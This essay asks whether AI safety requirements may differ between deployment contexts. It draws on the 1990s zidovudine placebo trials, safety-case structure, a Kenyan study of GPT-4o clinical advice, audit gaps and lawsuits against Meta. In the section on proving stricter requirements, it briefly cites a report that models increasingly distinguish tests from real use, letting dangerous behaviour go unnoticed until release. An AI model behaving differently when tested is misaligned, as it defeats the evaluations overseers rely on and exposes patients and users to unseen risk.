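# Whether AI safety requirements may justifiably differ across deployment contexts

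## The question, and the drug trials that first raised it

Developers release the same AI system in many countries, which differ in how well they can catch its mistakes and remedy the harm. One question in AI governance is whether the safety requirements for the system may justifiably differ too. A very similar question arose in medical ethics in the 1990s, when doctors and officials fought over drug trials in poor countries. The arguments from that dispute are still the best developed available.

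Suppose a company sells the same AI assistant in two countries, where it suggests diagnoses and drug doses to clinic staff. In the first country, a doctor checks each suggestion before it reaches a patient, a medical regulator has reviewed the product, and patients who are harmed can sue. In the second, the clinics have no doctor, no regulator reviews software, and almost no one who is harmed can sue. If the assistant suggests a dangerous dose once in 200 cases and the doctor in the first country catches nine out of ten of these errors, one patient in 2,000 gets a dangerous dose there, compared with one in 200 in the second country.

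A *safety requirement* is a condition that an AI system or its deployer must meet before or during use, such as a maximum error rate or review by a qualified person. The *deployment context* is the place, users, institutions and laws around the system in use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated context. The company's safety case for the first country relies on the doctor's check, so the same argument lacks a premise in the second country. *Recourse* is a harmed person's practical ability to complain, sue or obtain compensation. A *relaxation* means accepting a weaker safety requirement in one deployment context than in another. The company needs one to sell in the second country without the doctor's check.

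The company has a respectable reason to ask. Where there is no doctor, the alternative to an unchecked assistant may be guesswork or no care at all. It also has a disreputable reason, because checking costs money and nobody in the second country can make the company pay.

### The zidovudine trials

Without treatment, between 13 and 48 percent of pregnant women with HIV pass the virus to their child. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France, protocol 076 of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), showed that the antiretroviral drug zidovudine, also called AZT, could cut transmission by about two thirds, from 22.6 percent on placebo to 7.6 percent. Women started taking it by mouth between the 14th and 34th week of pregnancy and received it intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The effect was so large that the organisers stopped the trial at its first interim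 analysis and offered the drug to everyone still enrolled. The regimen soon became standard care in the United States.

Most infected women lived where no health service could pay for the regimen. Estimates of its wholesale price ran from $614 to $895 per person. In a September 1997 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Msamanga and Fawzi put average health spending in sub-Saharan Africa at $11 per person a year. The regimen also required early antenatal visits and intravenous equipment. Researchers therefore looked for cheaper alternatives: vitamin A, vaginal washing, immune globulin and shorter courses of zidovudine. They tested most of these against placebo, in countries where pregnant women with HIV otherwise got no treatment.

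*Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* (Saha, 1998) reported that Peter Lurie came across some of the placebo trials at a professional conference in Côte d'Ivoire. He and Sidney Wolfe, both of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 18 trials begun since the 076 result, involving more than 17,000 women. Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* gives the same numbers. Two of the trials were in the United States, and both gave antiretroviral drugs to every woman. Of the 16 in developing countries, 15 left some or all of the women without these drugs.

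Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos*, sent to the US health secretary in 1997, estimated the deaths that would result from the trials by calculating how many more infants would be infected. In the 15 trials, 10,028 women would receive a placebo or an unproven treatment. If 22.6 percent of them passed on the virus, compared with 7.6 percent on the 076 regimen, 1,504 more infants would be infected, 1,002 of them in trials funded by the United States. The figure for the placebo groups alone was 714. The larger figure assumes that none of the unproven treatments worked. Both figures also compare the trials with what the researchers could have provided. Without the trials, the same women would have gone untreated, and the two sides disagreed over which comparison was the right one.

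### The case against and the case for

Lurie and Wolfe made their charge public in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. Angell (1997), the journal's executive editor, backed them in the same issue in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She started from equipoise, the rule that a doctor may randomise patients between two treatments only if there is no good reason to think one of them is better. Giving a placebo breaks this rule once an effective treatment exists. She cited the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which then promised every participant, including those in control groups, the "best proven" treatment. She argued that researchers are responsible for everyone they enrol, and that informed consent is not enough on its own because researchers know so much more than their subjects.

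She then compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, even after penicillin had become widely available. Defenders of Tuskegee had argued that the men would have gone untreated anyway and that the findings would be of special value to people like them. She pointed out that the sponsors of the zidovudine trials were offering much the same two excuses. Calling a placebo the "local standard of care" was, in Angell's words, "a self-serving justification after the fact".

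Her principle is narrower than the Tuskegee comparison makes it sound. The same issue carried a placebo-controlled trial of tuberculosis prevention in Ugandans with HIV. Angell thought a case could be made for that placebo, because it was still uncertain whether the preventive drugs worked in people with HIV. She would not accept that it was permissible because Ugandans normally got no preventive drugs. Scientific doubt could justify a placebo, in other words, and poverty could not. (The phrase "standard of care" hides several different standards, of which London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, distinguishes four.)

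The comparison caused anger, and Studdert and Brennan (1998) record in *Clinical trials in developing countries* that two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over it. The comparison is fairly accurate about the excuses but not about the trials themselves. The Tuskegee investigators deceived their subjects and were not looking for a treatment, whereas the zidovudine researchers sought consent and were trying to find a drug regimen that poor countries could use.

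The main defence came in October from the heads of the two US agencies that had sponsored many of the trials, Harold Varmus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and David Satcher of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), they conceded that using poor populations to test drugs meant only for rich countries would be plainly wrong, but held that these trials sought something the host populations could use. They argued that nobody had shown that the 076 regimen worked in developing-country conditions, that those countries could not afford it, and that only a placebo comparison would give a definite answer about safety and effectiveness where the trials took place. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, defenders also argued that the regimen required medical monitoring that local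 services could not provide, and that a faster trial would spare more infants.

In *International Research Ethics*, a lecture for the NIH's own bioethics department, Steel says a health ministry needed to know whether a short course was better than nothing, by how much, and whether it was worth scarce money. With only a few dollars to spend per person, the ministry could never buy the long course, so knowing whether the short one matched it would not have helped. Transmission rates varied a good deal from place to place, so using the rate in the American placebo group might have been misleading.

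Researchers in the host countries questioned whether the critics were entitled to object. Edward Mbidde of Uganda called the criticism "ethical imperialism". David Ho, the director of an AIDS research centre in New York, repeated the phrase in Time and wrote that Africans had created the trials for Africans, with their people's good in mind. Local review boards had approved the designs. Public Citizen replied that the members of such boards are mostly researchers, usually from a higher social class than the women in the trials, and that they could gain prestige and perhaps salary from foreign projects. It also disputed the sponsors' claim of local support, citing an internal CDC memo from January 1995 about how some Ivorians had reacted to the placebo design. One memo and an American scientist's word are not enough to establish whether the host countries were willing, and neither is much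 evidence of what the pregnant women thought.

### Could the researchers have avoided the placebo?

Part of the dispute was about how large and long the trials had to be. The alternative to a placebo trial was an equivalence trial, which gives every participant an active treatment and tests whether the cheap regimen is worse than the expensive one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Defenders of the placebo trials said this would need too many women and take too long. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials*, estimated that an equivalence trial would need 620 women, compared with 500 for a placebo trial, and one or two extra study sites could make up the difference.

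The standard formula shows what the 620 rests on. For two groups of equal size, each needs roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

women, where p is the expected transmission rate and d the margin. The two z values rise with the certainty demanded: z₁ is 1.645 if the trial may wrongly declare equivalence 5 percent of the time, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of confirming an equivalence that really exists. With p at 10 percent and d at 6 percentage points, the answer is about 309 per group, or 618 in all. So the figure of 620 is reasonable, if 6 points is a reasonable margin. Cut the margin to 3 points and the trial needs nearly 2,500 women.

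The margin is an ethical choice because it sets how many extra infections a cheaper regimen may cause and still count as good enough. The one trial in a developing country that gave zidovudine to every woman, which a Harvard team ran in Thailand with NIH money, used a margin of 6 percentage points. Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues (2000), who reported the trial in *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*, chose that figure by weighing clinical risk against savings in cost and logistics. With a reference rate of around 7 percent, it allowed infections to nearly double. Lurie and Wolfe held this trial up as the model of ethical design, and it did treat its participants much better than the other trials did. Like them, it allowed for a somewhat worse outcome in poor countries, but its investigators specified in advance how much worse and left no participant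 untreated.

The ethics committee at Studdert and Brennan's school at Harvard considered and rejected a placebo group. By their account, the committee never had to settle whether standards may differ between countries, so the Harvard design did not come from a firm commitment to one standard everywhere either. An equivalence design was feasible, and a placebo might not have met even Thailand's own standard, since a regimen like 076 seemed likely to become widely available there soon. Studdert and Brennan declined to predict what the committee would have decided in other circumstances.

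### What the trials found

The placebo trial in Bangkok, run by the CDC with Thailand's health ministry, finished first. Shaffer, Chuachoowong and colleagues (1999), in *Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand*, randomised 397 women between May 1996 and December 1997. Half took zidovudine twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours in labour, and the other half took placebo. All received infant formula, because breastfeeding can also transmit the virus. The short course halved transmission, from 18.9 to 9.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 15 to 71 percent.

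The Harvard trial enrolled 1,437 women at 27 Thai hospitals between June 1997 and December 1999. It compared four regimens, in which mothers started treatment at 28 or 35 weeks of pregnancy and infants received it for six weeks or three days. At the first interim analysis, the transmission rate was 10.5 percent when mother and infant both had the short course, against 4.1 percent when both had the long course. The investigators stopped the regimen that was short for both and gave the long infant course to babies of women in that group who had not yet delivered.

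| Trial | Treatment | HIV transmission |
|---|---|---|
| ACTG 076 | Placebo | 22.6% |
| ACTG 076 | Full regimen | 7.6% |
| Bangkok | Placebo | 18.9% |
| Bangkok | Mother from 36 weeks, infant untreated | 9.4% |
| Harvard | Mother from 35 weeks, infant 3 days | 10.5% (stopped early) |
| Harvard | Mother from 35 weeks, infant 6 weeks | 8.6% |
| Harvard | Mother from 28 weeks, infant 3 days | 4.7% |
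| Harvard | Mother from 28 weeks, infant 6 weeks | 6.5% |

Studdert and Brennan noted that both camps claimed vindication when the CDC and the Thai government announced the Bangkok result in February 1998. The defenders had a clear answer from fewer than 400 women in under two years, which led the sponsors to stop using placebo both there and in Côte d'Ivoire. Treatment Action Group ran its report under a headline about silenced critics. The critics could point to the 37 babies infected in the placebo group, compared with 18 in the short-course group. At the rate the Harvard trial later found for its longest regimen, the placebo group would have had about 13 infections, roughly two dozen fewer. Lurie and Wolfe added that the result should have surprised nobody, since data from 1993 already showed that most transmission happens in the last weeks of pregnancy and during delivery. That was a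 good argument that a short course would work, but the 1993 data could not have settled much about how well it would work, which a ministry needed to know to set its budget.

The Harvard results favour the critics more. Ordinary hospitals, many of them rural, were able to run the trial with every woman on zidovudine. The trial also showed that the short course left many preventable infections, and that starting the mother seven weeks earlier while treating the baby for only three days worked as well as the longest regimen. A comparison with placebo alone would have missed this. Even the longest regimen was a simplified version of the original, costing $174 rather than about $800. The defenders' best reply is that Lallemant and colleagues had to cite rates from earlier placebo trials to show that the short course was still better than nothing. Some doctors also doubted that poor countries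 could use the finding. An editorial summarised by the Guttmacher Institute objected that treatment from 28 weeks requires earlier and more frequent antenatal care, and therefore a strong health system.

The equivalence trial's full results appeared more than two years after the Bangkok announcement, which seems to count against its design. Lurie and Wolfe blame the delay on the NIH, whose reviewers, they say, insisted on a placebo group and held up the trial for several years before giving way. They also dispute that speed saved lives. South Africa supplied 52 percent of the subjects for another placebo trial, which had strikingly positive results, but by 1999 its government had still not funded even a pilot programme. If that was at all typical, much of the case for using a placebo fails, because it rested on benefits that would follow once the results were known.

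### How far the comparison with AI carries

The invented company and the trial sponsors are in much the same position. Neither caused the shortage of doctors or money that makes the weaker standard look tolerable. Each comes from outside with far more wealth and expertise than the people affected, and largely sets the terms. Each also brings something those people would otherwise lack, so each can argue that the people would have had nothing anyway. The objections to that argument when sponsors make it, including the charge of exploitation, also apply when the company makes it.

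The defenders' strongest argument is harder to apply to AI. Varmus and Satcher could say that researchers needed the placebo group to learn something, and that the knowledge was meant for the participants' own countries. A company that drops the doctor's check from its dosing assistant learns nothing it needs. It saves money or reaches clinics it could not otherwise serve. The company might be able to defend a small pilot with careful records as research, but it cannot defend a general release that way.

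Trials also end, while a commercial product has no last patient or scheduled analysis unless someone imposes one. The Bangkok investigators stopped enrolling at 397 women, and the Harvard team had decided in advance when it would look at the data and how large a difference would halt a regimen. At one dangerous dose in 200, a million unchecked suggestions mean 5,000 dangerous doses, and the count keeps rising for as long as the product is sold. The kind of harm also differs, because a woman on placebo faced the risk she would have faced at home, while the assistant can cause a patient to receive a wrong dose that no one would otherwise have given.

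Some differences favour the company. It assigns nobody to a group that gets nothing, and it can correct its software later for everyone at once. Angell's argument also relied on the duty that medical investigators owe to each person they enrol. A software vendor has never taken on such a duty to its users, so anyone who wants to hold the company to the first country's standard in the second has to explain where its obligation comes from.

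## List what the safety case assumes and check what is missing

Nobody can judge the company's request without knowing which protections it relied on in the first country, whatever it owes patients in the second. Those protections appear as assumptions in its safety case, so the first step is to list them and check whether each one also exists in the second country.

### How a safety case is built

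*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim to establish, typically that risk stays below a stated threshold. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and the evidence supports the smaller claims. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds: the intended setting, the assumptions about safeguards and the uses the developer rules out. The burden of proof is on the developer, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds.

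For the dosing assistant, the objective might be that no more than one patient in 2,000 gets a dangerous dose. Two claims support it, one about the assistant's error rate and one about the share of errors that the doctor stops. A test on old patient records could support the first claim, and an experiment in which doctors review planted errors could support the second. The scope is clinics where a doctor reads every suggestion. Outside that scope, the test on old records may still be evidence of the assistant's error rate, but it no longer follows that the objective is met.

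Buhl and colleagues want the scope to specify which changes in the deployment context, such as wider access, require an updated case. A developer that follows this advice cannot apply its old conclusion to a new country without updating the case. But developers often release general-purpose systems to anyone with an account. The case then has to hold for the clinic without a doctor too, or exclude that clinic and explain how the developer will keep the system out.

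Some safety engineers think AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that in established industries the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI developers mostly argue, at release, that testers found nothing bad enough to stop it. The paper says aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. Without that work, a case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. If a case is written only once, for release, nobody has an occasion to notice later that the doctor has gone.

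Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Even a mediocre safety case is useful for judging whether relaxing a requirement is justified, because it has to state assumptions that an outsider can check.

### Three meanings of "different standards"

People who argue over different standards for different countries are often arguing about different things, which two terms help to separate. A *risk limit* is the amount of expected harm judged acceptable, as distinct from the measures used to stay within it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards have taken effect.

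Sometimes the risk limit stays the same and only the measures change. The company might keep the limit of one dangerous dose in 2,000 by building a more accurate model for the second country, or by restricting the assistant there to drugs that are hard to overdose on. Patients bear no more risk than before, so there is little to object to.

Sometimes the risk limit itself changes. If the company asks the second country to accept one dangerous dose in 200, it is asking for ten times the harm per patient. The Harvard team in Thailand openly made a similar, smaller choice when it set in advance how many extra infections it would accept from a cheaper regimen.

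Sometimes the rule is the same everywhere but nobody enforces it. By law, Buenos Aires could use its facial recognition system only to look for listed fugitives. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) recounts that a court-ordered examination found officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and that the system was ruled unconstitutional. An unenforced rule is in one respect worse than an openly relaxed one, because nobody has admitted to accepting the higher risk that people bear, so nobody has had to defend it.

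The EU's AI Act, sometimes cited as proof that safety requirements may vary, varies them according to what the system is for. It bans a few practices and puts heavy duties, including human oversight, on high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants. Chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are machines, and spam filters face almost no duties. Because these differences are based on risk, a system for sorting job applicants has the same duties in Bulgaria as in Denmark, though Danes are much richer. If anything, the Act's logic counts against the company, because taking the doctor away makes the same use more dangerous.

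One common rule makes it hard to tell a change in safety measures from a change in the risk limit. Buhl and colleagues describe how other industries require operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" when it is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. A clinic without a doctor has fewer practicable ways to reduce risk than a teaching hospital, so the same rule, fully enforced, can allow more residual risk in the clinic. A company that says it applies one standard everywhere should be asked for its estimate of the residual risk in each place.

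### Oversight: an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics

The assumption that a human checks the machine is nearly universal in medicine. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that regulations around the world require a licensed professional to stay responsible for safety-critical decisions about patients. How much this protects patients depends on how often the professional stops bad advice, which has now been measured in ordinary clinics.

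Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi, staffs its clinics mainly with clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In early 2024 it built GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, into its patient records. Clinicians could click a button during a consultation to get comments on the case, which they could follow or ignore. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these consultations, from 16 clinics between July and September 2024.

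The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, and only 3.4 percent of the responses contained invented or clinically inaccurate content. But 115 responses (7.8 percent) included a recommendation that the panel judged potentially harmful, 37 of them a major concern and 78 a minor one. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem. Clinicians appeared to adopt the potentially harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. The human check therefore appears to have stopped 42 percent of this advice.

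The same clinicians used the good advice much less. Their first notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the records, and the model's advice led them to remove at least part of the risk in 118 of these (22 percent). In another 362 cases, the model gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan. Clinicians acting as a safeguard should accept good advice and reject bad advice, but by these figures they came closer to doing the opposite.

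The model probably misled clinicians fewer than 67 times, so that comparison is less damning than it looks. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the cases that the panel had flagged as major, they found that many were judgement calls and that one evaluator had contributed 10 of the 37. In most of them, the model's error was failing to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice just by leaving the notes unchanged. But this does little to show that clinicians are an effective check on the model, because people struggle to catch their own mistakes when a machine has just confirmed them.

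Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, which is reassuring, but there were only 67 cases. If 4 percent of cases where clinicians adopted harmful advice led to a bad outcome, the chance of seeing none in 67 would still be about 6 percent. The study can rule out frequent serious injury but provides little evidence about rare injury. It also had no comparison group, which a randomised trial in Kenya was designed to include.

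How far the numbers apply elsewhere is uncertain. Penda's clinics have reliable computers, laboratories and regular staff training. A rural dispensary may have none of these, so the human check could easily be weaker there. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and Penda used it without adding Kenyan guidelines. A current model would very likely give less harmful advice, but there is no similar reason to expect that busy clinicians have become better at spotting it.

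### Regulation: who reads the safety case?

A safety case also needs a critical reader, because without one every other premise rests on the developer's word. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, an independent party reviews the developer's argument before a board or regulator acts on it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public documents up to August 2026. High-income countries score well above the rest. Upper-middle-income countries score about the same overall as the poorer group, which is weaker on technical evaluation and on assigning responsibility. This is thin evidence about poor countries, since only three of the 24 have lower-middle or low incomes. The ratings also measure published arrangements, so a country could score well with a good law and no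 inspectors.

The results are more informative about rich countries. Only six of the 24 countries have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and only five have them for controlling risk at deployment. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income, so at least seven of those lack stable incident reporting. The company should check that the regulator in its first country does what the safety case assumes. If it does not, the gap between the two countries is smaller than it seemed, because patients in the first country are also less protected than the company thought.

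Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the auditing organisation Eticas, looked for independent checks on systems already in use. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. For Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean, they found no fully published independent audit. By comparison, a British government study in 2024 counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom.

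Some audits stay secret, and some auditors cannot get access to the system. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of needing welfare intervention. Eticas found that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children whose data had not been used in training. The client received the report in March 2020 and never released it. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people across government records but could not get access.

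Eticas sells audits, so it has a financial interest in its conclusion that the world needs more of them. Its count is still useful, and anyone who knows of other published audits can correct it. Unpublished audits must exist beyond the two that Eticas discloses, but an audit that no outsider can read is of little use to a patient or a health ministry. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the shortage comes from a lack of funding, not skill, because auditing capacity grows when there is paid demand for it. If they are right, a company cannot treat the absence of auditors in a poor country as fixed, because it could pay for an audit itself.

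### Recourse: suing Meta in Kenya

The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent harm, and a judgment can compensate people it failed to protect. Several cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook, show how this works when the defendant is a foreign technology company. The system at issue in the most serious of them is the algorithm that decides which posts people see. It differs greatly from a dosing assistant, but the legal obstacles would be much the same.

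In 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. In December 2022, his son Abrham Meareg petitioned Kenya's High Court with the Katiba Institute and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom other posts had targeted. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content. Meta denies liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *How lawsuits in Kenya seek to hold Meta accountable*.

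According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), Meta first argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case because the company is not registered in Kenya and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to a court in the United States. The High Court refused to dismiss the case because Facebook posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Meta told the court that Sama, the contractor reviewing the posts, stopped this work in March 2023, three months after the filing. In November 2026, almost four years after the case began, the judges were still due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence, and the claim had not come to trial.

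Meta also argued that former content moderators, who had reviewed violent posts for it through contractors, could not sue a foreign company in Kenya. It lost on appeal in September 2024. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reported that the case would go to trial unless the parties settled, and that negotiations had already stalled once. The dispute was still going on two years later. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a renewed call by The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

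In the United States, Meta settled with a coalition of state attorneys general in August 2026, days into a trial over harm to teenagers. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* that Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and to change its products. The comparison with Meareg's case is not quite fair, because the American plaintiffs were state governments with large legal staffs and they brought different claims. American law also shields platforms from many suits over what their users post, so Meareg might have done no better in California.

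People in poorer countries do sometimes have legal recourse. In September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled that Meta had no valid legal basis for profiling Nigerian users for advertising. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court gave the company eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 is trivial for Meta, but an order to change how it handles data in Nigeria may not be.

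So "patients there cannot sue" is too crude an entry for the list. It is more useful to ask how long a case takes, who can afford to bring it, and whether the company has anything within the court's reach. The last question should worry anyone judging the dosing assistant. The High Court relied on a review centre in Nairobi, and it would have much less to rely on if a company sold software over the internet and had no office or contractor in the country.

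### The model may also be less safe in another language

Like the safeguards around it, a model's error rate can differ between countries. A test on English records in one country may not predict the error rate in Swahili or Hausa in another. XSafety, a benchmark published in 2023, tested four language models in ten languages on 14 kinds of safety problem. All four gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. Newer models have since replaced those four and the gap may have narrowed, but a developer cannot assume that it has closed.

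Other AI services have shown the same pattern. Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India, all of which found that performance fell sharply on Indian faces and voices. These audits measured accuracy rather than safety, but accuracy is closely tied to safety in a dosing assistant that takes spoken notes. In the Kenyan clinics, the model made mistakes with local shorthand and facts. It interpreted "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that level can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

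### What a missing reviewer does to the requirement

The effect of a weak or absent reviewer can be put in numbers. If the model gives harmful advice in a share *h* of cases and reviewers stop a share *c* of it, the share of cases in which harmful advice gets through is

r = h × (1 − c)

In the Kenyan study *h* was 7.8 percent. If reviewers had stopped 90 percent of errors, like the doctor in the invented example, harmful advice would have got through in 0.8 percent of cases. The reviewers actually stopped 42 percent, so it got through in 4.6 percent, nearly six times as many. If a safety case assumed the 90 percent figure and the risk limit is 0.8 percent, the model has to give harmful advice less often to meet the limit.

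| Share of harmful advice that reviewers stop | Model's rate of harmful advice | Cases where it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed) | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| 42% (observed) | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| 42% (observed) | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 0% (no reviewer) | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With reviewers as effective as those observed, the model's own rate must fall to about 1.3 percent. This figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.6 percent because of statistical uncertainty about how much the reviewers stopped. With no reviewer, the rate must fall to 0.8 percent, a tenth of what it was.

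The formula is probably too favourable to the company because it assumes that reviewers stop the same share of errors however good the model becomes. Improving the model presumably removes the obvious errors first, leaving those that are harder to spot. Clinicians who rarely see a mistake may also stop looking for one. If so, the model has to be even better than the table suggests. The formula also counts minor and lethal errors equally, so a serious assessment would apply it separately to each level of harm.

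A stricter requirement is also harder to prove. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful recommendations is below 0.8 percent, a tester needs about 375 cases in a row without one. For a rate below one in 2,000, the tester needs about 6,000. The cases must come from the new place and be in its languages. Tests before release have also become less trustworthy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous behaviour can go unnoticed until after release.

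Nobody has measured what share of errors regulation and recourse catch. They help mostly by shortening the time a fault goes unnoticed, because developers learn about faults from incident reports and complaints. Suppose an update causes the dosing assistant to suggest a dangerous dose in one extra case in 200, and the clinics see 10,000 patients a month. The fault will produce 50 extra dangerous suggestions if a regulator notices it after a month, and 600 if nobody notices it for a year.

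A missing safeguard is therefore, at first, a reason to demand more of the model. The company instead wants to drop the doctor's check and leave the model as it is. It may have a good argument for this, that an unchecked assistant is better than what the patients have now. But that is an argument for a higher risk limit, and it has to be strong enough to outweigh the presumption in favour of a stricter requirement.

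## Choose the standard to compare with

The company argues that an unchecked assistant is better than what patients in the second country have now, assuming that this is the right comparison. Defenders of the zidovudine trials made the same assumption when they accepted a placebo, while critics compared the trials with American care. London found that the two sides were arguing about two issues at once, and that separating them gives four possible standards.

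The *standard of care* is the level of treatment owed to trial participants, above all to those in the comparison group. People disagree about whether to set it by the community where the trial runs or by the best hospitals anywhere. They also disagree about whether to use what people actually receive (a *de facto* standard) or what they ought to receive, based on expert judgement of what is effective (a *de jure* standard). For a local *de jure* standard, experts also consider what is attainable and sustainable in that community.

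| Standard | Zidovudine trials | AI medical adviser in a clinic without doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Local de facto | No treatment, so a placebo was acceptable | Whatever advice patients get now, which may be none |
| Global de facto | The 076 regimen, because American women received it | As much checking as doctors in rich countries actually do |
| Global de jure | The 076 regimen, because experts judged it best | A doctor's check of every suggestion |
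| Local de jure | The best proven prevention that the host country could sustain | The best safeguards the clinic could sustain, perhaps fixed dose limits and a doctor on the phone for risky drugs |

The two global standards led to the same conclusion in the 1990s, so nobody needed to distinguish them. For AI they could differ a good deal, because busy doctors in the first country may skim the suggestions they are supposed to check. London sees no reason to hold one community to another's habits unless those habits reflect good judgement about what works, so three serious candidates remain.

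### What people get now

Steel calls the usual defence of the local de facto standard the "no loss" view. On this view, a trial may give people less than the world's best care if it deprives them of nothing they would otherwise have received. The women on placebo would have had no zidovudine without the trials. Similarly, the company does not deprive a clinic of a doctor if the clinic has none.

But current care may be poor for bad reasons. London considers groups that are denied a treatment their country could readily provide. Researchers who compare a new drug with the care these groups now get learn nothing the country needs, because the better remedy is to extend the existing treatment. Similarly, a clinic may lack a doctor because the country has trained too few, or because the health ministry posts nearly all of them to the capital. The "no loss" view treats both cases alike, although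 in the second the ministry could send a doctor.

High drug prices can also keep the local standard of care low. *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* (Marouf and Esplin, 2015) reports the complaint that drug companies' prices largely determine that standard. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* (Landes, 2005) adds that after the debt crisis of the 1980s, international lenders imposed reforms that eroded health services in poor countries. Landes argues that rich countries helped create these conditions and so cannot cite them as neutral facts.

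Landes also separates what a country can give its citizens from what a sponsor can give the people in its trial. Defenders of the placebo groups argued only that they had no need to supply the 076 regimen to those women, not that they were unable to. Similarly, the clinic cannot afford a doctor, but the company may well be able to pay for one on the phone.

Annette Rid, who gave an earlier version of Steel's lecture, concluded that the de facto standard "is not defensible".

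### The best care anywhere

Angell and others who attacked the trials wanted the global de jure standard. It protects participants well, because no sponsor can use local poverty as a reason to give them less. London objects that it also rules out the trials these critics preferred. Lurie and Wolfe wanted to compare the short course with the 076 regimen. Most experts expected the short course to do worse, so the women assigned to it would also have received care believed to be inferior to the world's best. Lurie and Wolfe could reply that the 1993 data on when transmission happens made it reasonably likely that the two would work about equally well. But that reply would justify only research on cheap treatments that might be as good as the expensive one, and poor countries sometimes need to know about treatments that are somewhat worse and far cheaper.

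The standard would also apply to those countries' own researchers. Mbidde had written to the NIH that these were Ugandan studies, done by Ugandans for the good of their people. Carel IJsselmuiden replied, in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that Tuskegee was a study by Americans on Americans. He was right that shared nationality doesn't excuse an unethical study. But if the global standard applies no matter who runs the study, Uganda may not look for an affordable second-best treatment for its own population. London says such a country can then only wait for the price of the best treatment to fall or become rich enough to buy it.

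His deeper objection is that "the best care anywhere" is not a coherent standard. If it means the best care possible regardless of cost, no country provides it. If it means the best care rich countries can sustain alongside everything else they must pay for, it is their local standard applied to everyone else.

The doctor's check in the first country illustrates his point. With one doctor, a dangerous dose reaches one patient in 2,000. A second doctor who independently caught nine out of ten of the remaining errors would cut that to one in 20,000. Hospitals do not hire the second doctor because they have better uses for the money. The first country's requirement therefore already reflects a judgement about what its health system can sustain.

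A requirement that works in one setting can also fail in another. Mothers on the 076 regimen had to feed their babies formula, which can be gravely dangerous where the water is unsafe. If one doctor had to approve every suggestion from 40 clinics, the approvals would probably add very little safety.
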